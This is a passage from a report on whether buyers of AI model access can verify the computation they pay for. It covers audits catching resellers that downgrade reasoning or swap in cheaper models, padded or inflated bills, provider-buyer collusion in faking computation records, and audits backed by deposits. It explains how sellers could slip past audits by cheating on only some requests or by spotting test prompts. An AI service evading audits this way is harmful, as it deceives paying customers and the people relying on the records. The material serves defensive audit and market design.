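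Zhang, Zhang and Liu tried this on 27 models from 11 companies and could certify 20. They built their own reseller, which either forwarded requests faithfully or secretly lowered the effort. Every faithful service received a certificate, as did 3.7 per cent of the downgraded ones, within the 5 per cent limit. For 13 models, certification cost no more than 20 cents.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu could not certify seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the most expensive. These models still reason at length on hard puzzles at low effort, so low and higher effort tend to succeed or fail on the same puzzles. An audit of Fable 5.2 would probably have cost more than $10. They point out that a downgrade does the buyer little measurable harm on such puzzles. It could do more harm to a legal memo, which no program can score.

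They then audited seven commercial resellers. One earned certificates for all 20 models. The other six each failed on at least one model, with 20 failures in 89 audits. In nine of the failures, both answers scored nearer to what low effort should achieve, which suggests a downgrade. In the other 11, both scored nearer to high effort, which suggests that the reseller ran more reasoning than the buyer asked for. One reseller in this second group charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as a reseller that respected the setting.

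A failed audit does not prove cheating. SWAP limits the chance of certifying a cheating seller but puts no comparable limit on the chance of failing an honest one. When the evidence is weak, the initial assumption of cheating stands. An honest seller will produce weak evidence if high effort does only slightly better than low effort, and the size of that advantage changes over time. On a channel that forwarded requests unaltered, Gemini 3 Flash's advantage at high effort was 26 percentage points on one date and 7 on another. Claude Sonnet 5 needed 104 pairs for a certificate on 24 October and 26 pairs on 11 November. The audit's budget is three times the number of pairs an honest service should need. If an auditor had set it from the November figure, the audit would have stopped at 78 pairs, and the honest October service would have failed.

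A real change in effort can also occur without deception. Some resellers state in their documentation that they treat the top two settings as "high", and a buyer who has read this has no grounds for complaint.

Some of the 20 failures are therefore stronger evidence than others. At one reseller, Gemini 4 Argon scored 1 per cent at high effort, compared with 100 per cent on the faithful channel. Whatever the cause, that buyer did not get the promised reasoning. At another, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90 per cent at high effort and 72 per cent at low effort, compared with 95 and 67 per cent on the faithful channel. Chance could easily explain differences this small.

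A certificate shows that high-effort requests did better than low-effort ones, but not that the buyer received all the computing they paid for. A reseller that downgraded "max" requests to "high" might still pass.

### Inflated bills

Lin and colleagues have the clearest evidence of overcharging. For each of ten resellers, they multiplied the reported token counts by the reseller's published prices and compared the result with the charge. Eight resellers charged the right amount. One charged $6.53 when its own figures implied $6.07, or 7.6 per cent too much. Another charged $11.09 instead of $6.81, or 62.8 per cent too much. A third reseller charged $10.14 for work that cost $2.27 through the official API, but this was not an overcharge because it had published the higher price. An out-of-date price list could have caused the two overcharges as easily as fraud.

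Wu and colleagues found that, for identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. On one question the official count was 36 tokens, and two resellers reported 4,416. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that reseller had billed for the extra tokens. It may have invented them, or it may have added a long hidden instruction to every request, in which case the model did process the tokens and the customer paid for real computing on text the customer had not sent.

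Other studies show only that a provider could overcharge, for example by reporting a longer split of the text into tokens than the model used. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) asked whether providers could still do this if they had to reveal the probabilities from which the model chose each token. An implausible split would then stand out, and they prove that finding the longest plausible one is computationally hard. However, they also wrote a fast program that finds plausible splits long enough to bring in more money than the search costs.

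*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, by members of the same group, describes a test that catches this kind of misreporting. In experiments, the test needed fewer than about 70 responses, with a less than 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest provider. The auditor must know the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but for a closed model the auditor needs the developer's cooperation.

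A provider can also pad the answer itself, so that every token on the bill is genuine. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, padded the answers of open models on their own machines, for example by adding a hidden instruction to elaborate. The answers became more than ten times as long on average, with little loss of accuracy. To detect padding, they ask a service for a longer answer and measure how much it grows, since an already padded answer grows less. Seven of 15 commercial services showed this smaller growth, which the researchers do not treat as proof of padding. All seven were among the 11 services that sold models other than GPT-4o mini, so the pattern may partly reflect how those models write.

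### Hosts of open models and first-party providers

Buyers can check a host of an open model more easily than a reseller of closed models, because they can download the weights, run them, and compare the host's outputs with their own. Galaxy reported uneven tool-call scores for identical weights, which shows that service varies between hosts but not why. A host might be saving money by using lower precision, or it might have made a mistake in the software that turns the model's text into tool calls. Hosts' thin margins suggest that they have little future profit to protect. If so, their concern for their reputation is not a strong reason for buyers to assume that the cause is a mistake.

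First-party providers have the most to lose, and the little evidence about them is mostly reassuring. In the billing test by Lin and colleagues, the official API's charge matched its published prices exactly. When Wu and colleagues asked Anthropic's API to turn off reasoning for Opus 5, it accepted the setting but returned a response with 182 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's API rejected a similar request for Astra with an error message. Anthropic's API did more computing than requested and reported it openly, which looks more like a fault or a misunderstood setting than a deception. The chess customer's charge for 466,818 tokens, described earlier, also came to light because OpenAI's own figures disagreed.

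The SWAP results suggest that it would be hard to catch a first-party provider that skimped on computation. Over the four dates, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy ranged from 71 to 87 per cent at low effort and from 89 to 97 per cent at high effort. Some of this variation may be chance, and some may come from changes Google made. An outsider who sees a score fall cannot tell whether the cause is a programming error, an update with side effects or a decision to use less computation. Repeated drops at busy hours, or only for customers who never check, would suggest intent, but internal records would be much better evidence. SWAP would not detect a developer reducing the reasoning at every level together, because high effort would still beat low effort and the service would still be certified.

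### What outside tests miss

A seller that cheats on only some requests is much harder to catch. Wu and colleagues measured this by mixing official responses with responses from cheaper models and running their test on 1,000 simulated samples of each mixture. The table shows how often the test detected the substitution.

| Model sold | Secret substitute | 10% of responses replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
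|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

At the list prices given earlier, a reseller that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna would cut its costs by about 24 per cent, and this test would detect the substitution 4 times in 100. Even that detection rate is optimistic, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions partly based on the same substitutes' answers.

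SWAP has the same weakness. Suppose that the high-effort answer wins 90 per cent of the time at an honest reseller, with no ties. If a cheating reseller downgrades a quarter of the high-effort requests at random, the high-effort answer wins half of those comparisons, and the overall rate falls only to 80 per cent. By Zhang, Zhang and Liu's formula for audit length, the honest reseller would need about 8 pairs to pass and the cheating one about 16. The audit would allow 25, so the cheating reseller would pass more often than not.

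Small reductions in precision can be hard to detect because a model's answers to the same prompt vary even when the provider is honest, and a slightly less precise copy may differ from the original by less than that variation. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cai and colleagues as evidence that simple comparisons of output can miss such copies. More sensitive tests need a local copy of the genuine model and its token probabilities, so they can be used to check hosts of open models but not sellers of closed ones.

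Miao and colleagues' own test prompts a model to pick a letter, a number or a colour many times, because models differ in which answers they pick most often. It needs 250 requests, which cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. A more sensitive test can raise more false alarms, and they found that minor changes in settings made some genuine models fail.

A reseller can also inspect each prompt and send suspected test questions to the real model, as Miao and colleagues note. Fresh numbers in every SWAP puzzle stop a reseller from storing the answers, but it could still recognise the test if a customer suddenly started asking about Nim.

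All these methods also work only if the tester wants to know the truth. SWAP's 5 per cent limit assumes that the tester picks the puzzles, tosses the coin and reports every audit. A tester who sides with the reseller can reveal in advance which requests belong to the audit, or repeat the audit until the reseller passes and publish only that result. If a cheating reseller has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that several resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages. Someone relying on the badge alone cannot tell how many attempts came before it, or whether the tester shared in the proceeds.

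## When a provider and a buyer gain by faking computation together

A buyer usually wants to know whether a computation took place, because the buyer bears the loss when a provider skimps. When the buyer wants the response for its own use and nobody else pays, the two gain nothing by agreeing to fake the computation.

Suppose a response costs the provider $1 to compute honestly and 1 cent to fake, and a genuine response is worth $1.50 to the buyer. An honest sale leaves them 50 cents better off in total, and the price only affects how they split that gain. If they agree on a fake, the provider saves 99 cents and the buyer loses $1.50 in value. Even if the provider passed on all of its savings, the buyer would be 51 cents worse off than with a genuine response.

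A buyer who would be content with a small model's answer can order one at the small model's price, so neither side needs to fake anything. When a provider cheats in a simple sale, as with the unnecessary reasoning in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, it gains at the buyer's expense, so it has to hide the cheating from the buyer.

This changes when a relying party pays for the computation record. The buyer can then profit without a genuine response if the relying party accepts the record, which the provider can supply.

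### Who might pay for a record

A consultancy might order a market analysis from an expensive model at its highest effort setting, then sell the text to a client with a receipt showing the model and the number of reasoning tokens. The client is the relying party. If the provider issues that receipt but uses a small model to write the analysis, the provider and the consultancy can split the savings. The text still has to look plausible, so k includes the cost of running the small model.

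Resale doesn't always create this opportunity. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* studies middlemen who query cheap models repeatedly to undercut a more capable one. In a test on fixing reported software problems with two sizes of the Qwen Coder model, simple versions of this strategy earned net margins of up to 40 per cent. The customers were paying for a solution they could verify and didn't need a receipt, so the middleman had no reason to forge one.

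Networks that pay coins for served requests are more exposed to this kind of faking. If the network adds newly issued coins to whatever the user pays, one participant can act as both buyer and provider, or find a partner, and profit at the expense of the coin's holders. Checking the responses doesn't prevent this. *PolyLink* (2025), a design for a network that rewards people for running models on their idle chips, has validators who score the quality of responses, but a correct answer to a question nobody needed answered would still score well.

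Without the extra coins, the scheme loses money. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* describes a small working network called BeeNet, which issues no coin and passes 70 per cent of the price to the machine's owner. A buyer and an owner who traded only with each other would together lose 30 cents of every dollar and receive nothing from anyone else.

A ranking by usage can also give a record value. If new customers choose from the top of a list of the busiest providers, each extra recorded request brings a provider a little more business, so it could offer a friendly customer free or refunded requests to raise its count. Here v is the business that one more record is expected to attract. It is hard to measure and probably shrinks once the provider is near the top.

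Finally, an employee may buy with an employer's money. The employer pays for the responses listed on the invoice, so a provider could list responses it never generated and pass part of the money to the employee who approved the purchase. This is an ordinary kickback, but it's easier to hide with AI outputs than with physical goods, because someone might notice that physical goods are missing.

### The condition for faking together

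Consider a request that the buyer makes only for its record. The relying party pays the buyer v. The buyer pays the provider some price P, and the provider spends k on faking the response and pays f to outsiders in fees, or destroys that amount if the rules require it. The buyer gains v − P and the provider gains P − f − k. Together they gain

(v − P) + (P − f − k) = v − f − k.

The price has dropped out, and any secret refund would drop out in the same way, because both are transfers between the colluders. If they fake n responses, with a probability p of being caught and a joint loss of L if they are, faking pays on average when

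n(v − f − k) > pL.

A provider cheating alone gains only c − k per response, the computing it saves. Colluders can gain more because v need not depend on the cost of computing. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* sets its penalties by assuming that a cheating worker gains only the computing it saves, and this gain must be less than the worker's pay if honest work is profitable. The paper lists other profits a worker might make, such as from reselling customers' prompts, as an open problem. A reward from a third party is another such profit.

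The condition is different for a buyer who also wants the output. The provider and buyer earn the same v whether the response is honest or fake, so faking saves them c − k but deprives the buyer of the output. A buyer who values the response at more than its cost will therefore still prefer an honest one, however large v is. The danger comes mainly from requests that nobody would have made without the reward.

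The cancelling of payments comes from research on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. On Ethereum in 2021, users submitted transactions with a fee, and a participant called a miner chose which ones went into the next block of the ledger. Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, analysed private deals between a miner and some users, which he calls off-chain agreements. Such a deal specifies what the users will bid in public, which transactions the miner will include, and how much money will change hands in private, possibly as a refund from the miner. He adds up the gains of everyone in the deal. Their payments to one another cancel, leaving the value of the transactions to the users, minus the miner's costs and any money that the rules destroy, or "burn". He proves that a fee system is safe from such deals exactly when some sensible way of bidding always gives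 the miner and the users the largest total they could reach together.

Miners can also submit fake transactions. In Roughgarden's model, a fake transaction costs the miner only the burned fee and a small handling cost, because the miner pays the rest of the fee to itself. Someone who owns both a provider and the account that buys from it is in the same position.

Suppose a network tries to discourage worthless requests by setting a minimum price of $1 per request. If the provider keeps 95 cents and the network burns 5, the provider can secretly return the 95 cents to the buyer, so the two together pay only 5 cents. Roughgarden finds the same weakness in a variant of Ethereum's rules that gives miners part of the minimum fee. Users whose transactions are worth little can pay the minimum in public and get some of it back in private. Under the rules Ethereum adopted in August 2021, the system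 burns the whole minimum fee, and he proves that no private deal can then make the miner and all the users involved better off.

Burning more of the payment raises f, which makes faking less profitable, but honest users have to pay the fee too. To make faking unprofitable at any scale, f has to be at least v − k. When k is close to zero, that fee cancels nearly the whole reward, leaving the network little reason to offer one.

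Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, found a more general limit. They looked for fee rules that meet three conditions. Each user has a bid that is best whatever the others do, the miner gains nothing by breaking the rules or adding fake bids, and no private deal is profitable. Among rules that don't use chance, only the trivial one, which earns the miner nothing, meets all three. Their theorem concerns auctions for scarce space on a ledger, so it doesn't carry over directly to a network that can serve as many requests as its chips allow. But it suggests that designers shouldn't expect a clever fee schedule to prevent collusion without making honest users worse off.

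### Market size when a third party is the victim

Suppose c = $1, k = $0.01, v = $1.10 and f = $0.05, and the expected loss, pL, is $50 million, for example from a 10 per cent chance of losing $500 million. Each faked response earns the colluders $1.10 − $0.05 − $0.01 = $1.04, so faking breaks even at $50 million/$1.04, or about 48 million responses. If the relying party pays for 10 million records, the colluders can gain at most $10.4 million, so faking isn't worth the risk, but in a market of a billion records they can gain $1.04 billion.

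When a provider cheats its own customers, its loss L can grow with its gain, because the customers it cheats are the ones it would lose. When the provider and its customers cheat a third party together, the customers stay, so L has to come from something other than lost customers.

Colluders can also increase n more easily than a provider cheating alone. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheap model can cheat only on requests from real customers. Colluders make up their own requests, and at a cent each they need few chips to answer them. The provider in the earlier example sold 10 million responses a month, so it would have needed almost five months to reach 48 million. A program could issue 48 million receipts much sooner. In practice, the limit on n is how many records the relying party will pay for before it becomes suspicious.

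Some schemes divide a fixed sum among all recorded responses instead of paying a fixed amount for each. Suppose a network shares out $110 million and honest participants record 100 million responses, so each response earns $1.10. Fake records reduce the payment per record, so colluders break even at about 105 million fakes instead of 48 million, and they can never take more than $110 million. This protects whoever funds the scheme but does little for honest participants. Once colluders have added 105 million fakes, each record earns about 54 cents, while an honest response still costs $1 to compute. Unless customers make up the difference, honest participants lose money and leave, and the colluders' share grows.

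#### What a provider's ordinary business adds to the loss

A provider with many ordinary customers has more to lose from exposure than one that exists only to issue records. Suppose the provider in the earlier example, with $5 million of future profit, had a 10 per cent chance of being exposed and would then lose all its customers. Its expected loss, pL, would be $500,000, so at $1.04 a record it would gain only if it forged more than about 480,000 records. With the same chance of exposure, a seller that had no customers and could replace its name and brand for $250,000 would gain after about 24,000. Colluders can choose their provider or set one up, so they will probably use one with little to lose.

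These figures assume that every ordinary customer would leave if the faking were exposed, which may be too strong. A law firm that gets good answers might not care that its provider had also forged receipts for a rewards programme. But the firm would have learned that the provider is able and willing to fake records, and it can't easily check the records it receives. Fines and criminal charges would add to L, whatever the customers did.

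The amount a provider could lose by forging records has to grow with the value of those records. If its ordinary business doubles when the rewards do, its temptation to forge stays about the same. But if a rewards programme grows quickly and the ordinary business doesn't, a once trustworthy provider may have good reason to start forging.

Budish (2024) makes a related argument about Bitcoin in *Trust at Scale*. Anyone can join the network that maintains Bitcoin's ledger, and the network accepts the version of the ledger with the most computing behind it. Someone who controls most of the computing power can therefore rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice. To prevent this, the network must pay honest participants enough to supply more computing power than an attacker would find worth buying. Budish shows that this pay must at all times be large compared with what an attacker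 could gain, and must double if the possible gain doubles. Payments to participants have averaged about $36 million a day in recent years.

An attacker may need much less than that, because whoever takes over the network also collects the block rewards. *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (Gans and Gandal, 2019) restates Budish's conditions and gives an example with Bitcoin at $10,000 and a reward of 12.5 bitcoins per block. It assumes the attacker needs only 1 per cent more computing power than the honest participants and must maintain it for six hours, or 36 blocks. After subtracting the rewards, the attack costs 0.01 × $125,000 × 36, or $45,000, so it is profitable if the attacker can cheat someone out of more than that.

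The collusion condition also requires the deterrent to grow in proportion to the value at stake, but the cost of the deterrent is different. Bitcoin's spending protects the ledger only while the spending lasts, so the network has to keep paying. Budish contrasts this with brands, reputations, collateral and the law, where a cheat loses something built up over years. He estimates that an attack on a cryptocurrency costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much if the attacker also loses the value of specialised equipment. A provider's ordinary business protects records in the same way, at no extra cost because the provider built it up for other reasons. But it protects them only up to a certain value, and a relying party that buys records worth more than that needs another deterrent.

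*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) reports only weak evidence that double-spending attacks make a coin's price crash. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that colluders who hold a coin are deterred from fraud because its exposure would destroy the coin's value. A crash would also hurt honest holders as much as the attackers. The paper proves that a network can confiscate an attacker's coins without harming anyone else, but only if the attacker holds less than two thirds of the coins locked up as deposits and messages reach everyone within a known time. These results are about attacks on the ledger itself, but they matter for AI records if the same ledger decides which records are genuine, because colluders with enough of the deposits could avoid punishment.

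### Real computation on pointless requests

If a relying party could be sure that a record was true, colluders would have to do the computing it describes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs for individual responses and considers the possibility that a provider colludes with its customers. The proof shows that the provider holds a detailed trace of the computation, and Song notes that producing such a trace afterwards costs at least as much as honest computing. Such verification raises k to c. The colluders' gain per response falls to v − f − c, so they still gain if v exceeds c + f.

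In the example, c + f is $1.05 and the relying party pays $1.10. The colluders can therefore send the model any request, compute the answer honestly, discard it, and make 5 cents. Verification cuts their profit per response by 95 per cent, but it also removes most of the risk, since an audit of the record would find nothing false. Unless the relying party forbids pointless requests and can recognise them, the colluders profit from the first response onward. The table compares the two methods.

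| Number of records | Expected gain from faking, if nobody verifies the records | Gain from real computation on pointless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | −$39.6 million | $0.5 million |
| 48 million | about zero | $2.4 million |
| 100 million | $54 million | $5 million |
| 1 billion | $990 million | $50 million |

The small market was safe from faking, but colluders there can still profit from pointless computation. At this reward, they would do real computing even if nobody verified anything, and would switch to faking only above about 50 million records, where saving 99 cents per record outweighs the expected loss. Pointless computation also wastes far more than it earns, since colluders would use up $1 billion of computing to make $50 million from a billion records.

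Verification still greatly raises the reward that a relying party can safely offer. If k is 1 cent and nothing else deters the colluders, any reward above 6 cents makes faking profitable. With perfect verification, the reward can go up to $1.05, which covers the full cost of an honest response plus the fee. A network that wants to subsidise useful requests can therefore offer large rewards, as long as it doesn't pay more than the computing costs.

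This limit is hard to apply because c differs between machines and between requests. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* estimates that the electricity to generate a million tokens on a home graphics card costs 7.8 cents if the card handles one request at a time, and half a cent if it handles many together at a combined 1,600 tokens a second. Electricity is most of the running cost for an owner who already has the card. A reward of 2 cents per million tokens would therefore lose money for an owner who handles one request at a time, but earn a profit of 1.5 cents for one who handles many together. Colluders write their own requests, so they can keep the card fully loaded at all hours and choose the requests that are cheapest to answer relative to the reward. The safe limit therefore depends on the lowest cost anyone can achieve, which may be well below the cost of serving real customers.

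Verification may also raise k by less than the full cost. Song's default settings tolerate a provider that leaves out just under half of the computing, on the grounds that common ways of cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, exceed that limit. Colluders who left out half would lower k to about 50 cents and the safe reward to about 55 cents. Song's system can use a stricter limit, but the proofs then cost more.

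Colluders might also compute one response and sell its record many times. Song's system includes a fresh number from the customer in each proof, to stop a provider from answering with a stored response. If the customer is an accomplice, the relying party should choose that number itself or at least reject any it has seen before.

A true record also doesn't show whether the request was made in good faith. Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025) give an example in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, from a kind of market not yet deployed at scale. A hospital pays other clinics for updates that improve its diagnostic model, and software decides which clinics to pay by comparing each update with a reference the hospital supplies. A dishonest buyer can supply a biased reference that favours a particular seller. Secure hardware would then faithfully compute what they call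 "a rigged valuation". Similarly, a research group could write a prompt that gives a model little chance of finding a proof, then collect a donor's money for a long, genuine and fully verified search. The donor could read the prompt, but might not be able to tell whether it was bad on purpose or through carelessness.

The limit on v is hardest to enforce when an employee spends an employer's money. For the employee and the provider together, v is the price the employer pays. A provider that charges more than its costs and fees therefore gains from useless work, and can share the gain with the employee who sends it. Klein and Leffler argue that such a margin discourages a provider from cheating its customers, but it can also fund payments to a customer's employees.

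Employees have already wasted computation without any provider's help. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies deliberately wasted tokens because they treated measures of AI use as targets. At Meta, an engineer had built a leaderboard that ranked employees by the tokens they used. It came down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had removed it without being asked. *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI tools every week and tracked their consumption on internal leaderboards. Some employees told the Financial Times that they had used an in-house system of AI agents to raise their usage figures.

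These reports rely on what employees told journalists, and they don't establish how much of the companies' AI use was wasteful. But they do show that people will generate useless tokens just to rank higher on a list, if somebody else pays for the computing. Proof that the model had generated the tokens would not have helped the employers, since nobody disputed this.

### Documented parallels

Financial markets have a long history of trades made only to appear in the record. In wash trading, a person or group buys and sells among its own accounts, so nobody's holdings really change but other traders see what looks like demand. The United States banned the practice in 1936.

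Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, measured wash trading on IDEX and EtherDelta, two exchanges that record every trade on Ethereum's public ledger. They examined about 8.9 million trades between 2017 and May 2020, looking for sets of trades that left every account involved with the same holdings as before. They found at least $159 million of wash trades, which affected more than 30 per cent of the coins on each exchange. For a tenth of the coins on EtherDelta, almost all the trading was wash trading. The exchanges charged fees of 0.3 per cent, so the wash traders would have paid them only about $480,000, plus the ledger's own charges. When f is that small, wash trading pays even if the appearance of demand brings only a slight benefit.

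Most of the wash trades involved a single account trading with itself, or two accounts trading with each other. Since opening an account costs almost nothing, Victor and Weintraud think one person with several accounts is a more likely explanation than several people working together. Trading with yourself avoids one of the main risks of collusion, that an accomplice will talk or keep the money. Someone who wanted to collect rewards for AI computing could do the same by running a small provider and buying from it under another name.

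The operator of an exchange that keeps its own private records can invent trades. Victor and Weintraud cite research finding that 26 unregulated exchanges faked up to 70 per cent of their trading volume, and they think the exchanges probably did so to climb the rankings. An invented trade is like a response that no model computed, whereas a wash trade on a public ledger is closer to real computation on a pointless request, because the trade takes place and the ledger records it correctly.

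The closest parallel in the AI industry involves x402, a protocol built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It lets a program pay for a single request to an online service without opening an account, and its backers expect AI agents to use it. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compares three estimates of what agents spent in 30 days. The protocol's website reported $24 million. The public ledger showed about $3 million. After the analytics firm Artemis removed payments that looked like wash trades, $1.6 million was left.

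The suspect share is at least as high by number of transactions. Vaughn, a writer for the news site Forkast, reports Artemis's estimate that about half of transactions were artificial, including some in which one digital wallet was both buyer and seller. Four Pillars, a research firm, gives an average of 64 per cent for the three months to early February 2026, and a one-day peak of 90 per cent.

All these estimates of artificial activity come from Artemis, which keeps its exact rules secret to stop people evading them, so outsiders can't check how often it mistakes a genuine payment for a fake. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchains, points out that scheduled jobs, load tests and self-dealing leave the same record on the ledger as a purchase by an AI agent. Some of the suspect payments may therefore come from developers testing their own software. Most of the activity that Levine describes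 is for developer tools, such as those that collect data from websites or rent out browser sessions, and none of the figures identifies a provider that faked a model's computation.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI provider and a buyer faking computation together. One reason may be that few relying parties yet pay for computation records, so there is little to gain. Another may be that a successful fake would leave no dissatisfied customer to report it. The studies of resellers described earlier couldn't have found such a case, because the researchers bought the responses themselves and had no reason to accept a fake.

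## The case for spot checks backed by forfeited deposits

A provider's reputation suffers only if customers notice that something is wrong. A network or marketplace can do more by checking a small random sample of responses and taking the deposit of any provider that fails a check. Supporters argue that nobody needs proof of every response, because a provider that cares only about profit will stay honest if cheating carries a high enough chance of losing its deposit.

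*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* uses a comparison with Bitcoin to explain why sampling suits AI outputs. Anyone can check a Bitcoin participant's work with a single calculation, so the network checks all of it. Checking a model's answer can take about as much computation as generating it. But while every entry in a shared ledger must be valid, sampling is enough for a market if it makes cheating lose money on average.

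### How large the deposit has to be

Shang and colleagues study networks in which a provider pledges coins as a deposit, often coins that already serve as a deposit on Ethereum (known as restaking). A verifier reruns each response with probability a. If the verifier finds that the response is fake, the provider forfeits a share s of its deposit D.

The buyer pays on delivery, so an honest provider and a cheating one receive the same fee. The cheat also saves c − k in computing, but on average it forfeits a × s × D. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable when

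a s D ≥ c − k.

The audit rate times the forfeited sum must be at least the saving from cheating. This applies the earlier condition for a provider cheating alone to one response, with p = a and L = sD.

Suppose that faking a response saves 1 cent, verifiers audit 1 per cent of responses, and each detected fake costs the provider 20 per cent of its deposit. The rule then requires a deposit of $5, because 0.01 × 0.2 × $5 is 1 cent.

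The rule works for a single response but not for a provider that keeps cheating. On average, the provider gets through 100 fakes before an audit finds one, so it saves $1 and forfeits $1. Its deposit is then $4, so the next detection costs it 80 cents, while another 100 fakes still save it $1. By the tenth detection, it has saved about $10 and forfeited $4.46. It can never forfeit more than its original $5 deposit, but 10,000 fakes would save it $100.

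Shang and colleagues work out how much larger the deposit must be. Let δ be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the provider today, which depends mostly on how likely it is to stay in the network. Constant cheating stops paying when

D ≥ (c − k)/(as) + (c − k)δ/(1 − δ).

The first term is the deposit from the one-shot rule, and the second is the present value of everything the provider could save in later rounds. In the example, with δ = 0.95, the deposit rises only from $5 to $5.19. That figure is for a provider that can fake at most one answer per round, and Shang and colleagues treat a day as a round. If the provider answers 1,000 requests a day and could fake each one, the deposit has to be about $200.

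They calculate that constant cheating would raise a provider's income by 1.5 to 8 per cent in three systems whose published settings pass the one-shot test. Nobody has observed this cheating, and the formula assumes that each deposit only just satisfies the one-shot rule.

The simplest remedy is to take the whole deposit and expel the provider at the first detection. The one-shot rule is then sufficient, and in the researchers' simulations every cheating strategy lost heavily. But a mistaken audit would ruin an honest provider, so existing systems take only part of the deposit. Shang and colleagues propose three other changes:

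- auditing a provider more often when its response times or the statistics of its text look unusual, or when other providers answer the same request differently;
- taking a larger share of the deposit from providers with worse records;
- keeping the deposit at risk for a time after the provider asks for it back.

In a simulation, the best steady cheating strategy still gained about 3 per cent when the basic forfeit was 20 per cent, but gained nothing when it was 30 per cent. A substitute that left no measurable trace would not trigger the extra audits. A network could also stop the penalties from shrinking by making a provider refill its deposit after each penalty before giving it more work.

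### Unpaid earnings as the deposit

Large deposits shut out people who own a suitable computer but have little money. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* proposes a network called the Open Inference Market, where providers don't need to deposit much money. Instead, the network holds back each payment for a period such as seven days, and a provider caught cheating loses everything it has not yet received. A provider that answers 2,000 requests a day at 1 cent each has $140 at stake.

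Before a provider starts work, the network's operator signs a record of the model, the price and which future random number will be used to decide on an audit. The provider delivers its answer, both sides sign a receipt, and the receipt goes into a public log. The random number becomes public only after that, and a fixed formula combines it with the receipt to determine whether the response is audited. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't secretly exempt a provider it favors.

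To deter cheating, the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit recognises a fake and by the provider's unpaid earnings must be at least the gain from faking one response. The paper cautiously assumes that this gain is the whole price of the response, $0.01. If an audit recognises 90 per cent of fakes, the provider with $140 at stake needs an audit rate of $0.01/(0.9 × $140), or about one response in 12,600. The paper doubles this rate for safety, to roughly one audit every three days.

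A provider with ten times as many requests has ten times as much at stake, so it can be audited at a tenth of the rate, which works out to the same number of audits. The cost of auditing therefore depends on how many providers there are, not on how much they sell. This gives spot checks an advantage in large markets that a fixed deposit doesn't have.

A new provider has no unpaid earnings to lose, so the network always audits its first response, then audits less often as the provider's unpaid earnings build up. Because even an audit misses one fake in ten, the provider also puts up a small bond, equal to 11 per cent of the price of one response. A provider handling 2,000 requests a day goes through about 21 audits before it has a full week's earnings at stake. A cheat that returns under a new name has to start again, so easily obtained names are less of a problem than in a market that relies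 on reputation.

The weak point is that an honest provider loses the same $140 if an auditor wrongly judges its response to be fake. If auditors make this mistake in 1 per cent of their audits of honest work, and audit one in every 12,600 responses, an honest provider loses an average of 0.011 cents per response, or 1.1 per cent of its income. Holding payments for twice as long would double the loss from each false accusation but halve the number of audits, so the average loss would stay the same.

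An honest provider loses a share of its income at least equal to the rate of false accusations divided by the rate of correct detections, multiplied by the gain from cheating as a share of the price. If honest providers will accept losing 1 per cent, and the gain is the whole price, auditors can wrongly accuse at most 0.9 per cent of the honest responses they check. The doubled audit rate lowers this limit to 0.45 per cent. If auditors exceed the limit, changing the size of the network or the length of the delay cannot compensate.

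Nobody yet knows whether auditors can meet this standard on a network of assorted home computers. The researchers sent 32 requests to BeeNet, a small working network. Sixteen used settings that should always produce the same answer, and the answers matched word for word within each model. Sixteen requests are far too few to measure an error rate below 1 per cent, and all the requests appeared to reach the same type of hardware.

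### Proving a random few responses

Outside auditors don't have the weights of a closed model, so *IMMACULATE* has the provider supply the evidence. The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its full-precision model, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. With each response, it sends a fingerprint of the scores from which the model chose each token. An auditor buys responses like any other customer, then reveals its identity and demands a proof for one it has just received. By then, if the provider changed the model or the scores, they would no longer match the fingerprints.

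To produce the proof, a program runs the request and the response's tokens through the committed model and measures how far the model's scores are from the ones the provider recorded. Rounding in honest service rarely causes a large difference. In tests with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the difference exceeded a chosen threshold for 0.017 per cent of tokens when the provider was honest, 1.7 per cent when the weights had half the promised number of bits, and 11 per cent when a much smaller Llama model had generated the text.

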